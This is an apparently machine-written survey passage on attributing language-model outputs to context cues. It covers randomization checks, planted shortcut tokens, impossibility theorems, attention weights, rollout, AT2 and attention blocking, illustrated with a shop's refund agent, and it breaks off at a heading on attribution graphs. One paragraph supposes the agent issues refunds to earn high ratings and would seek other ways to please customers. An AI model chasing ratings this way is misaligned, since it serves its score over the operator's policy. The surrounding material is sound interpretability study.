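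Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that randomization tests and removal tests give different rankings of attribution methods. For three image classifiers, they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) were clearly better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients at finding the regions whose blurring lowered the prediction. Under randomization, Guided Backpropagation and LRP did worse than the gradient methods.

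Gradient methods pass the randomization test partly because their scores are noisy. If a method assigned every pixel a new random number each time, its scores before and after randomization would be uncorrelated, so it would do very well on the test. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for the similarity measure SSIM. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically between neighbouring inputs that they resemble noise.

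Randomizing from the top also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the image, the upper layers can't use it, whatever their weights, so a faithful method should score that part near zero both before and after randomization. Units with strong activations also still tend to dominate the output when the weights are random. Suppose a layer has equal numbers of strongly and weakly active units, and the strong ones are at least ten times as active. The formula of Binder and colleagues then gives at most about a 3% chance that the weak group contributes more than the strong group to a unit in a random layer above.

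Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 possible labels still correlated strongly with the original scores. If the output barely changes, its explanation should barely change too. Transformers have the same structure, since every layer adds its result to its input. If we randomized one layer of the shop's agent, it might well still choose the refund, and the memory's attribution score should then stay high. So it makes sense to first check that the randomization has changed the target score.

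Whether a method passes the randomization test can also depend on whether researchers compare signed scores or absolute values. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients pass the test if the comparison uses signed scores. Using signed scores seems clearly right for agents, because a policy line that encourages refunds and one that discourages them can have scores of equal size, and a comparison of absolute values would treat them as the same. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the test on image models and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, but it still compares absolute values, on the grounds that sign conventions may differ between the two sets of scores.

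### Why passing is not enough

Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only to check whether the scores change at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a useless method would pass if it assigned random numbers. So would one that took perfectly faithful scores and reversed all the signs, making the cue that did most to cause the refund appear to have done most to prevent it. The reversed scores would still change with the model because they depend on it in every detail.

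Failing the test is more informative than passing it, provided that the target score changed and there was no reason to expect the same explanation. For the shop, the test would take one extra attribution, on a copy of the model with random weights. The copy wouldn't issue a refund, but we can still compute the probability it gives to the original refund call and attribute that. If the policy also scores highest in the random copy, its high score in the real model may come from the text or the network's design.

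There is less evidence from language models than from image classifiers. Binder and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kokhlikyan and others, who ran the checks on image and text classifiers and found that the same method can perform very differently when the model and task change. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes a related experiment on larger models, though it concerns internal features rather than context cues. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they trained sparse autoencoders, which split the model's internal activity into many features. They then measured how well another language model could use a written description of a feature to recognize the texts that activate it.

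Features from models with random weights got results closer to the trained model's than to a control's. A feature can therefore have a description that predicts where it is active, even in a model that has learned nothing. This is a reason to be careful with any explanation that relies on how well people can describe its features, though it doesn't show that cue scores fail the test.

### Planting a cue that the model must use

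Randomization can show that scores depend on the model, but not that they pick out the right words. Testing that requires a case in which we already know which words matter. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created such cases in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by training text classifiers to rely on invented tokens.

They started with three datasets: short film reviews (SST2), long film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They added 20% more examples to each by copying real texts, inserting special tokens and changing the labels to match. They used three kinds of rule, or "shortcut", to match labels to tokens.

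| Shortcut | What decides the label |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1 |
| Token in context | "#0" or "#1" decides the label, but only if a further special token is also present |
| Ordered pair | Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first decides the label |

For the rules with two tokens, some of the ordinary texts also had one of the tokens added by itself and kept their original labels, so a model couldn't do well by reacting to one token and ignoring the other.

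Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the rules. On new texts that all contained a shortcut, the models got at least 99.7% of the labels right. Models trained only on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. A review's own wording could still sometimes have pointed to the same label as the planted token, as in the OR model. In a further test, the researchers chose the shortcut to contradict the original label, and the results were very similar.

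This gives an answer key without asking people which words look important. Each attribution method ranks the tokens of a text, and its precision is the share of planted tokens that it ranks first, or in the first two places when a pair is planted. In SST2, where texts average 20 tokens, random ranking would give a precision of roughly 5% for single tokens and 9% for pairs.

Bastings and colleagues tested integrated gradients in eight configurations, combining two target scores (the logit or the probability), two baselines (zero embeddings, or a mask or unknown-word token) and two numbers of steps (100 or 1,000). They also report results for a padding baseline. The table shows the lowest and highest precision across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut for BERT, the larger of the two models they tested.

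| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| LIME (3,000 altered texts, unknown-word token) | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, logit, mask | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients, probability, mask | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, logit, padding | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients, probability, padding | 0.10 | 0.81 |

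LIME, like ContextCite, fits a linear model to the results of randomly removing words. The gradient norm did best, although some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length lowered the precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues say this explains why a concurrent study, which averaged the components, found a planted token in SST2 only 12–13% of the time.

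Two settings of integrated gradients that users might overlook, the target score and the baseline, made a large difference. For the single-token shortcut in long reviews, precision was 0.99 with the logit as the target and a mask baseline, but 0.21 with the probability as the target and a padding baseline. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference except for the token-in-context rule with probabilities. In later tests, Enguehard also found that extra steps made little difference to faithfulness.

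With a zero baseline, integrated gradients on BERT matched gradient times input exactly in all nine cases, for both target scores and both numbers of steps. This is probably because BERT, like most current models, rescales its embeddings, so the target score may stay flat along most of the path, and the extra points would then add nothing to the gradient at the real input. This would also explain why both methods did badly, since gradient times input would be close to zero for every token, including the planted ones.

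The ranking changed on the other model, an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut there, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context rule on long reviews. The gradient norm had a precision of about 0.5 on the two-token rules, which is what a method scores if it always finds one token and misses the other. Missing one would be a serious mistake in an audit. The token-in-context rule, like the AND model, needs both cues, so an investigator who saw only one would misunderstand what the model was doing.

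These results are better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with human judgement, but they cover a narrow range of cases. The planted tokens were unlike any normal word and completely determined the label, whereas a memory of past refunds uses ordinary words and may only make another refund somewhat more likely. Precision also depends only on the tokens' ranks, so the gradient norm is not penalised for having no sign. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment once, on classifiers with two labels, and they warn that other models or shortcuts may give different results.

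An investigator could adapt the protocol to a generative agent without training it. For example, the system prompt could state that the agent must issue a refund if the memory contains the code "K7". The investigator would first run the agent with and without the code to confirm that it follows the rule, then check whether the method ranks the code and the instruction above everything else. Success would show that the method can find this kind of cue in that model. The method might still miss a cue that works through many small hints.

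### A proof about complete and linear methods

Experiments can't rule out that a better configuration would have worked. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit that holds for every configuration of a large group of methods. The limit concerns questions about how a model's output would change if one input feature changed, such as whether a higher credit score would have helped someone who was refused a loan.

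The theorem applies to methods that are linear and satisfy the completeness axiom. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

Take an input *x*, a feature *j* with the value *x*ⱼ, and the range from *x*ⱼ − δ to *x*ⱼ + δ. Let *g*₀ and *g*₁ be any two ways in which the output could depend on the feature inside that range, such as rising and falling. Someone looks at the attribution scores and has to guess which of the two the model follows. The theorem needs two assumptions:

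- The feature can take values beyond both ends of the range, and the baseline has some probability of falling in that outer region.
- The class of possible models includes every function that follows *g*₀ or *g*₁ inside the range and consists of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions if *g*₀ and *g*₁ are themselves made of straight pieces.

Then, for every complete and linear method and every rule for guessing from its scores:

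$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Specificity is the probability of guessing correctly when the model follows *g*₀, and sensitivity is the same probability when it follows *g*₁, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Their sum is 1 for a coin toss (½ + ½) and for always guessing *g*₀ (1 + 0). No rule that uses the scores can guarantee a sum above 1.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but get the same scores. We can construct such a pair by hand for a single feature. In this example, the feature's value is 1, the baseline is 0 and the range is 0.8 to 1.2, and straight lines join the points in each row.

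| Model | *f*(0) | *f*(0.8) | *f*(1) | *f*(1.2) | Score, *f*(1) − *f*(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near the input | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Falling near the input | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Completeness fixes the score at *f*(1) − *f*(0), which is 0 for both models. If a rule guesses "rising" with probability *p* when the score is 0, it is right about the first model with probability *p* and about the second with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so the rule's worst-case probabilities of being right about each kind of model can't add up to more than 1. We could give either model any other score by choosing a different value for *f*(0). With more features, we make the output independent of the others, and linearity keeps this feature's score the same.

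The trick works because the score depends on the model's behaviour all the way to the baseline, while the question is only about behaviour near the input. It doesn't require features to interact. The OR and AND models, by contrast, get equal scores because their two cues interact, so models that behave differently can get the same scores for at least two separate reasons.

### How much the theorem rules out

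The guarantee fails for the worst model in the class, which might be contrived, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For a very simple family of functions with one random coefficient, they proved that the score and the slope at the input have different signs at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained small networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each network, they used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in nearly all the tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images, where each feature was a single pixel, changed by no more than 10% of its range. It is doubtful how far these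 results apply to cues the size of a sentence, but they show that the failures aren't confined to models built for the proof.

People do draw conclusions that the theorem shows are unjustified. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on patients' survival. In general, a score of zero doesn't show that the output is insensitive to a feature, and a positive score doesn't show that increasing the feature would increase the output.

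An investigator of the shop's agent could avoid the theorem by changing one of its premises, most easily the question. If the operator wants to know what would happen without the memory, the investigator can compare the input with a baseline that lacks only the memory. The model then has no outer region in which it could behave differently unnoticed. However, two ordinary runs, one with the memory and one without, would answer the same question.

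The theorem also doesn't cover cues that are either present or absent, because it needs features with more than a few possible values. But when both cues are absent in the baseline, the memory gets the same score in the OR and AND models, so no rule based on the scores can determine whether clearing the memory would stop the refund. If both models are possible, specificity and sensitivity again add up to at most 1.

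We could also restrict the class of models. All the common methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. A large network isn't linear, but its response to a handful of cues may be nearly additive, as it was for the two sentences about Antarctica in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' work. This depends on the model and context, so we have to test it by running the model on combinations of cues that we didn't use to compute the scores.

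Finally, an investigator could choose a method that isn't complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always use the plain gradient to determine whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided that the changes are small enough. Leave-one-out isn't complete either. But methods that the theorem doesn't cover can still be unreliable, as the results for gradients on images show.

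### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model on inputs that answer it. They prove that this works when the output can't change too abruptly. Suppose that changing a feature by one unit changes the output by at most *L*, and we want to know whether any change of up to δ can move the output from 0 to at least ε. We try *n* random values in that range and declare the feature relevant if any of them has an effect. We will then never raise a false alarm, and the probability of detecting a real effect is

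$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *L* = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, ten runs detect a real effect about 89% of the time, and twenty runs about 99%. This requires no attribution score. The number of runs needed grows exponentially when several features may change together. In the paper's example, detecting whether ten pixels matter with a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

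Questions about agents often take much less computation to answer, because a cue in a prompt has fewer settings than a pixel. Two evaluations of the refund's log-probability are enough to find the effect of deleting the memory, and four cover every combination of the memory and the definition of success. The number of evaluations becomes a problem when the operator doesn't know which of 40 components to suspect. Attribution scores are then useful for choosing what to test, and a mistaken score leads to some extra runs instead of a false conclusion.

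### Correlated features and repeated cues

A newer impossibility result comes from *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers. The paper proves that when features are correlated, and so carry much the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is higher, stable if it stays the same for every model that the training process might produce, and complete if it decides every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

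For the proof, suppose that a credit model has two correlated features, income and the ratio of debt to income, and that retraining it with a different random seed can reverse which one has the higher attribution. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for every model. But the ratio has the higher attribution in some of the retrained models, so the ranking isn't faithful to them.

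The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the premise that retraining reverses the order of the two features, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. They argue that it holds whenever training treats the two features alike, and they report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, which shows that the conclusion follows from the premises but not that the premises fit a given model.

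The preprint's numerical predictions are rougher. For models made of many small decision trees, the basic formula predicts that one of two features with a correlation of 0.9 will get about 5.3 times the attribution of the other. In the preprint's experiments, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The preprint also wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but integrated gradients satisfy both.

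The theorem seems to apply to a context that repeats a cue. Suppose the shop's refund rule appears in both the system prompt and the policy document. Whenever one copy is present, so is the other, and several trained versions of the model might rely on them in different proportions. The theorem would then rule out any single ranking of the two copies that is faithful to every version. After an operator updates the model, the old ranking might not hold, even if the agent issues the same refunds as before. But the two copies differ in position and surrounding text. If training reliably taught models to rely more on the copy in the system prompt, the order would never reverse and the theorem wouldn't apply.

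It doesn't apply to an audit of one run either. The weights are then fixed, so stability across retrained models isn't at issue and a faithful ranking is possible. Repeated cues are difficult in a single run because of overdetermination, which would be present even if every retrained model were identical.

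## Attention weights as evidence that a cue was used

The model computes attention weights every time it runs, so they are the easiest internal evidence to obtain about which cues it used. The shop's memory can only influence the refund through attention, but a high weight on the memory does not prove that the memory mattered.

Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. For each position, a head compares a list of numbers called a query with a list called a key at every position it can see. Softmax turns the results into attention weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output at position *i* as

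$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \, f(x_j)$$

Here α*ᵢⱼ* is the weight on position *j*, and *f*(*x*ⱼ) is the transformed value vector, which the head computes from the numbers at position *j*. The head passes on their product, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much a token contributes. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value that would add 0.1 to the target score before weighting, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value that would add 3.0. After weighting, the first adds 0.09 and the second adds 0.30. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) criticizes several published interpretations of attention for leaving out the length of the value vector.

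Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the length of the transformed vectors matters in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The token that separates two paragraphs often received very large weights, but its transformed vectors tended to be short when the weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06). Lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their average, so ignoring them is a serious error for separators and punctuation and usually a smaller one for other words.

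### What a position stands for

Before the first attention layer, each position holds information only about its own token. The layer's heads then add information from other positions, and later layers operate on the combined result. If the customer's message comes after the memory, the message's positions may hold information from the memory by the tenth layer. A head there that puts all its weight on the message may therefore be passing on information from the memory.

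*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that information from different tokens mixes heavily across positions. A trained linear transformation could still largely recover the original token at a position, though less well in later layers. An attention weight on the policy's text in a late layer is therefore some evidence about the policy, but it could also reflect any text before the policy. In most agents it can't reflect text after the policy, because each position in the model receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

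### Agreement with gradients and removal

Researchers argued about whether attention weights explain predictions before most of them used transformers for these tasks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and substantially different weights should produce a different prediction.

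Their main models were small classifiers in which a recurrent network (an LSTM) processed the text in both directions and a single attention layer took a weighted average of its outputs. The tasks included classifying film reviews and hospital records, answering questions about a text and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they also trained models that processed each word separately before the attention layer. The table shows average Kendall correlations, which are 1 when two rankings of the words are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

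| Attention compared with | Model before the attention layer | Lowest and highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Recurrent network | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| Leave-one-out | Recurrent network | 0.05 to 0.44 |
| Gradients | Each word separately | 0.48 to 0.84 |

On long film reviews, the correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.37, so the two put about 68% of word pairs in the same order. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so those gradients leave out a word's effect on the weights. Leave-one-out, which includes that effect, gave similar results.

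The premise is questionable because gradients and leave-one-out aren't ground truth. Both miss the two causes in the OR model, so a method that disagreed with them could be right. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but they point out that the two measures agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. We'd expect some of that agreement, since both measures have the same blind spot. The contrast between the models is harder to dismiss. Attention agreed with the measures much better when each position still represented one word, which suggests that mixing information across positions caused much of the disagreement.

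Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding standard, asking only whether the weights correctly ranked the inputs to the attention layer by importance, regardless of what those inputs represented. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. The classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings.

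Removing the input with the highest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, which supports using attention weights as evidence. But in 84% to 90% of the documents, neither removal changed the decision of the recurrent models that attended to whole sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often supported the same label, which would mean these decisions were overdetermined.

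Serrano and Smith removed inputs in ranked order until the decision changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. In all 16 models that combined information from different words before the attention layer, ranking by gradients beat ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. This comparison somewhat favours gradients, because they took the gradient with respect to the same weights they then set to zero. In models that didn't combine words first, attention generally did as well as gradients or better.

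### Different weights with the same prediction

To test the other premise, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights in a trained model. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found weights almost as different as their measure allowed. The main exception was hospital records that the model classed as showing diabetes, probably because a few words were decisive.

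Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected this experiment. The parts of the model that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of it. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any model would produce the replacements. Alternative weights were also easy to find, because a film review averages 179 words and the model reduces them all to a single number.

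Their other objection is that an alternative explanation doesn't make the original one false. The OR model supports this objection. The definition of success could have replaced the memory, but that doesn't show the memory played no part. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated this. They thought an explanation should highlight every plausible reason, but allowed that others might accept one sufficient reason.

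Wiegreffe and Pinter then looked for alternatives under stricter conditions. They trained new models to imitate the original's predictions on every text while keeping their attention weights as far from the original's as possible. They also trained models in which every word got the same weight. The table shows F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1. The last column gives the average distance between the imitator's weights and the original's, which can't exceed 0.69.

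| Task | Original | Equal weights | Imitator | Distance of imitator's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |

Even trained models can make nearly the same predictions with quite different weights, although the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found. On two further tasks, both about news, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks because attention can't explain much about a model whose performance barely depends on it.

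They also gave each set of weights to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On long film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. The result shows that the original weights mark words useful for the task. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be useful for predicting the label without being the reason for this model's prediction.

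The imitators are also weaker evidence against attention than they seem, because an imitator may reach the same predictions in a different way. Its weights therefore don't show that the original's weights misdescribe the original. The experiments do undermine the inference from "the model attended to this word" to "the model made this prediction because of this word". Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that their results should make people hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful account of a prediction.

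### What carries over to transformers

None of these models was a transformer. They had only one or two attention layers, the last of which fed directly into a classifier, and Serrano and Smith state that they did not test multi-headed attention or self-attention. A transformer with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 sets of weights for each position, so it has no single attention map to accept or reject as evidence.

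*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides in 2019 relied mainly on experiments, but *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves that a similar ambiguity exists in transformers. If a text has more tokens than a head's vectors have dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output. Take a head with one dimension and three tokens with the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0, 1, 0) and (½, 0, ½) both give 2. A real head may have 128 dimensions, but an agent's history can easily run to 10,000 tokens, so there are far more weights than the output can determine.

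Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply applies to this proof too. The model computed one set of weights, and its queries and keys may be unable to produce the others. The computed weights correctly record how the head mixed its inputs. The proof shows only that the later layers, which receive the mixture, would have done the same if the head had used certain other weights.

### Attention sinks

Attention weights in transformers have a further problem that didn't arise with the older classifiers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), heads in every layer put a disproportionate weight on the first token of a text, sometimes 20–50% of the total, even when that token is a meaningless marker. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, so a head must still distribute its full weight when no token is relevant.

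The sink makes this nearly harmless because its value vector is usually short. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to show that a head's output can be no longer than the weighted sum of its value vectors' lengths. If the sink has a weight of 0.95 and a length of 0.1, and all the other vectors have a length of 2, the output's length is at most 0.095 + 0.1 = 0.195, so the head contributes almost nothing at that position.

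The first token can attend only to itself, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. It therefore holds the same numbers in every prompt that begins with it, and a weight on it can't carry anything from the memory or the policy. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, created sinks at other positions by changing which tokens a position could see or by increasing the variance of its numbers, so a token doesn't need a special meaning to become a sink. There is some disagreement about how much information sinks hold. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that also process images, cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that affects the output.

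In an audit, an investigator who adds up the attention weights for each component may count the sink as part of the system prompt, because the system prompt comes first. The definition of success in that prompt would then seem to be the main influence on the refund, and on every other action too. Leaving out the first token removes the largest part of the error, but separators and punctuation inside the other cues can also collect weight without contributing much.

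### Norms and rollout

Kobayashi and colleagues replace the weight α with the length of the vector that the head passes on, ‖α*f*(*x*)‖. This deals with sinks, because a large weight on a short vector gives a small number. But length doesn't capture direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and a long vector may change the model's choice of greeting but not the difference between the refund and lookup logits. The measure also describes only one layer at a time, so it doesn't solve mixing.

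Attention rollout addresses mixing instead. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, follow the weights back through all the layers. Let *A* be the table of a layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads. Each layer adds its result to what was already at a position, so rollout averages *A* with the identity matrix *I*, which stands for a position keeping its own content. It then multiplies the layers together:

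$$R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A} = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + I)$$

Suppose that in the first layer, the customer's message attends to the memory with weight 0.8 and to itself with weight 0.2, while the last position attends only to itself. In the second layer, the last position attends only to the message. The second layer's weights alone give the memory a score of 0. Rollout halves the attention weights in each layer and assigns the other half to the position itself. The memory therefore makes up 0.4 of the message position after the first layer, and the final scores are 0.2 for the memory, 0.3 for the message and 0.5 for the last position.

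Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed with gradients and with the effect of blanking out words better than raw weights did. They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each token. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention and judged them by measures taken from the same network.

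Rollout still leaves out the value vectors and the MLP layers, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats its results as a description of propagation under an approximation, not of how the model's internal numbers changed. Sinks can also dominate rollout scores. If every position gave the first token half its weight in every layer, rollout would assign that token a quarter of the remaining score in each layer, and after 32 layers only 0.01% would be left for all the other tokens.

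A more basic limitation for an operator is that neither rollout nor the norm measure uses a target score. The memory therefore gets the same number whether we ask why the agent issued a refund rather than looking up the parcel or why it didn't send a greeting. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* gets scores for a particular output by combining layer-wise relevance propagation with gradients, so attention is only one part of its method.

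### Fitting attention to the effects of removal

Attention heads differ in how informative they are. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the length of a field goal. One head puts high weights on the distances in the match report, while two others put high weights on unrelated words. Averaging all the heads, a common shortcut, mixes the useful ones with the rest.

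Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. It gives head *h* in layer ℓ a coefficient θ and calculates the score of a cue *s* as

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h} \, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

Attn is a head's total attention weight on the cue's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. Suppose one head has an Attn of 0.6 for the memory and 0.1 for the policy, and another has 0.1 and 0.7. A plain average over the two heads ranks the policy first, with 0.40 against 0.35. A weighted sum with coefficients of 2 for the first head and 0 for the second ranks the memory first, with 1.2 against 0.2.

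The coefficients come from removal tests. For each of 2,000 example texts, the researchers ran the model 32 times, each time hiding a random set of tokens (half of them, on average) from attention, and recorded the probability of the original response. They then fitted the coefficients so that the sum of the visible tokens' scores tracked the log-odds of that probability, as in ContextCite. This takes about 64,000 model runs but has to be done only once for each model.

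AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with tasks that included summarizing news, answering questions and tracing an answer back to the model's written thoughts. On the two removal tests from the ContextCite work, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient norm. It did about as well as ContextCite, which needs at least 32 runs for every response. That held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did quite badly.

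Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of a single forward pass. Compared with using 32 runs per response, it saves enough time to make up for its training after roughly 2,000 responses, which a busy shop's agent might produce in a day. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as ones trained on the task itself, though the study did not test them on tool calls.

AT2 succeeds because it uses removals as the evidence about cause and attention only to predict their results. Predicting them this way takes little compute. An operator can check AT2 by removing the memory in a sample of runs and comparing the change with the prediction. Like any linear predictor, AT2 can't represent the OR or AND model exactly. It also applies the same coefficient to every token that a head attends to, although the tokens' value vectors differ, so it may be accurate on average but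 wrong about a particular refund.

### Cutting attention instead of reading it

Attention weights show where a head attends, but researchers have to change the weights to find out whether that attention affects the output. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse. A head attends to a cue if its average weight on the cue is high. Its attention is necessary if lowering that weight to 0.01 reduces accuracy, and beneficial if raising it to 0.99 improves accuracy.

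In Maka and colleagues' translation tasks, the right word depends on a cue in the surrounding text, such as the noun that a pronoun refers to. Across four language models, a head's average weight on the cue did not necessarily relate to how well the model translated. The researchers think the models have redundant heads. If so, reducing one head's weight on the cue may have no effect even though the model relies on the cue, just as removing one cue has no effect in the OR model.

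Experimenters can also block all attention from one part of a prompt to another. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters a passage, a question and four possible answers, in that order. They then blocked attention from the answer options to the passage in every head. The final position, where the model chooses an answer, could still attend to both. They also tried putting the passage last, where the options can't attend to it because they come before it. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

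| Dataset | Passage first | Passage first, path blocked | Passage last |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 39.1 | 30.5 | 32.9 |
| SciQ (science) | 94.2 | 60.9 | 86.9 |
| RACE-M (reading, middle school) | 74.3 | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| RACE-H (reading, high school) | 69.5 | 38.9 | 48.8 |
| Average | 69.3 | 42.5 | 54.5 |

Blocking the path lowered accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on average, with similar drops for the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Ok and Lee conclude that the models need to compare each option with the passage while they process the options, and that the final position can't fully make up for a missed comparison. An attention map could not have established this, because the attention weight from the options to the passage can be high even if the path makes no difference.

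When the passage came last, the options had no access to it either, yet accuracy was 12 points higher than with the block and nearly the same as with no passage at all. The block therefore did more than withhold the passage's information. Softmax gives the blocked positions' share of the weight to the remaining ones, a pattern that did not occur in the models' training, so this disturbance probably caused some of the fall in accuracy.

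Ok and Lee ran a test in the other direction, trying to raise accuracy rather than damage it. They took the internal numbers that a model had computed for the options when the passage came first and inserted them into a run with the passage last. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.5%, about 40% of the way to the result with the passage first. Repeating the options after the passage instead raised it to 62.8%.

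For the shop's agent, cuts like these could separate routes that deletion doesn't distinguish. We could block attention from the refund call to the memory, so that the memory can still affect the call through the agent's written thought and the customer's message. If the agent still issues the refund, the direct route wasn't necessary. We could then also block attention from the thought and the message to the memory. If the agent still issues the refund, the reason may be the words of the thought, which the agent wrote while it could see the memory and which blocking attention won't change. To test that, we have to remove the memory and let the agent reason again.

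## Attribution graphs: tracing influence from prompt to output

Even if removal tests, gradients and attention all give the shop's memory a high score, the operator still doesn't know how the model interpreted it. The model may have treated the past refunds as evidence that refunds earn high ratings, or as a precedent for handling complaints. Clearing the memory would stop the refund in both cases, but an agent that seeks ratings may then find another way to please the customer, while one that follows precedent might only need better examples. To distinguish these cases, the operator needs evidence about the steps between the memory and the refund.

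Attribution graphs are meant to show those steps for one prompt and one output token. Most later work builds on the version in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes how to construct and test them.

### From neurons to features

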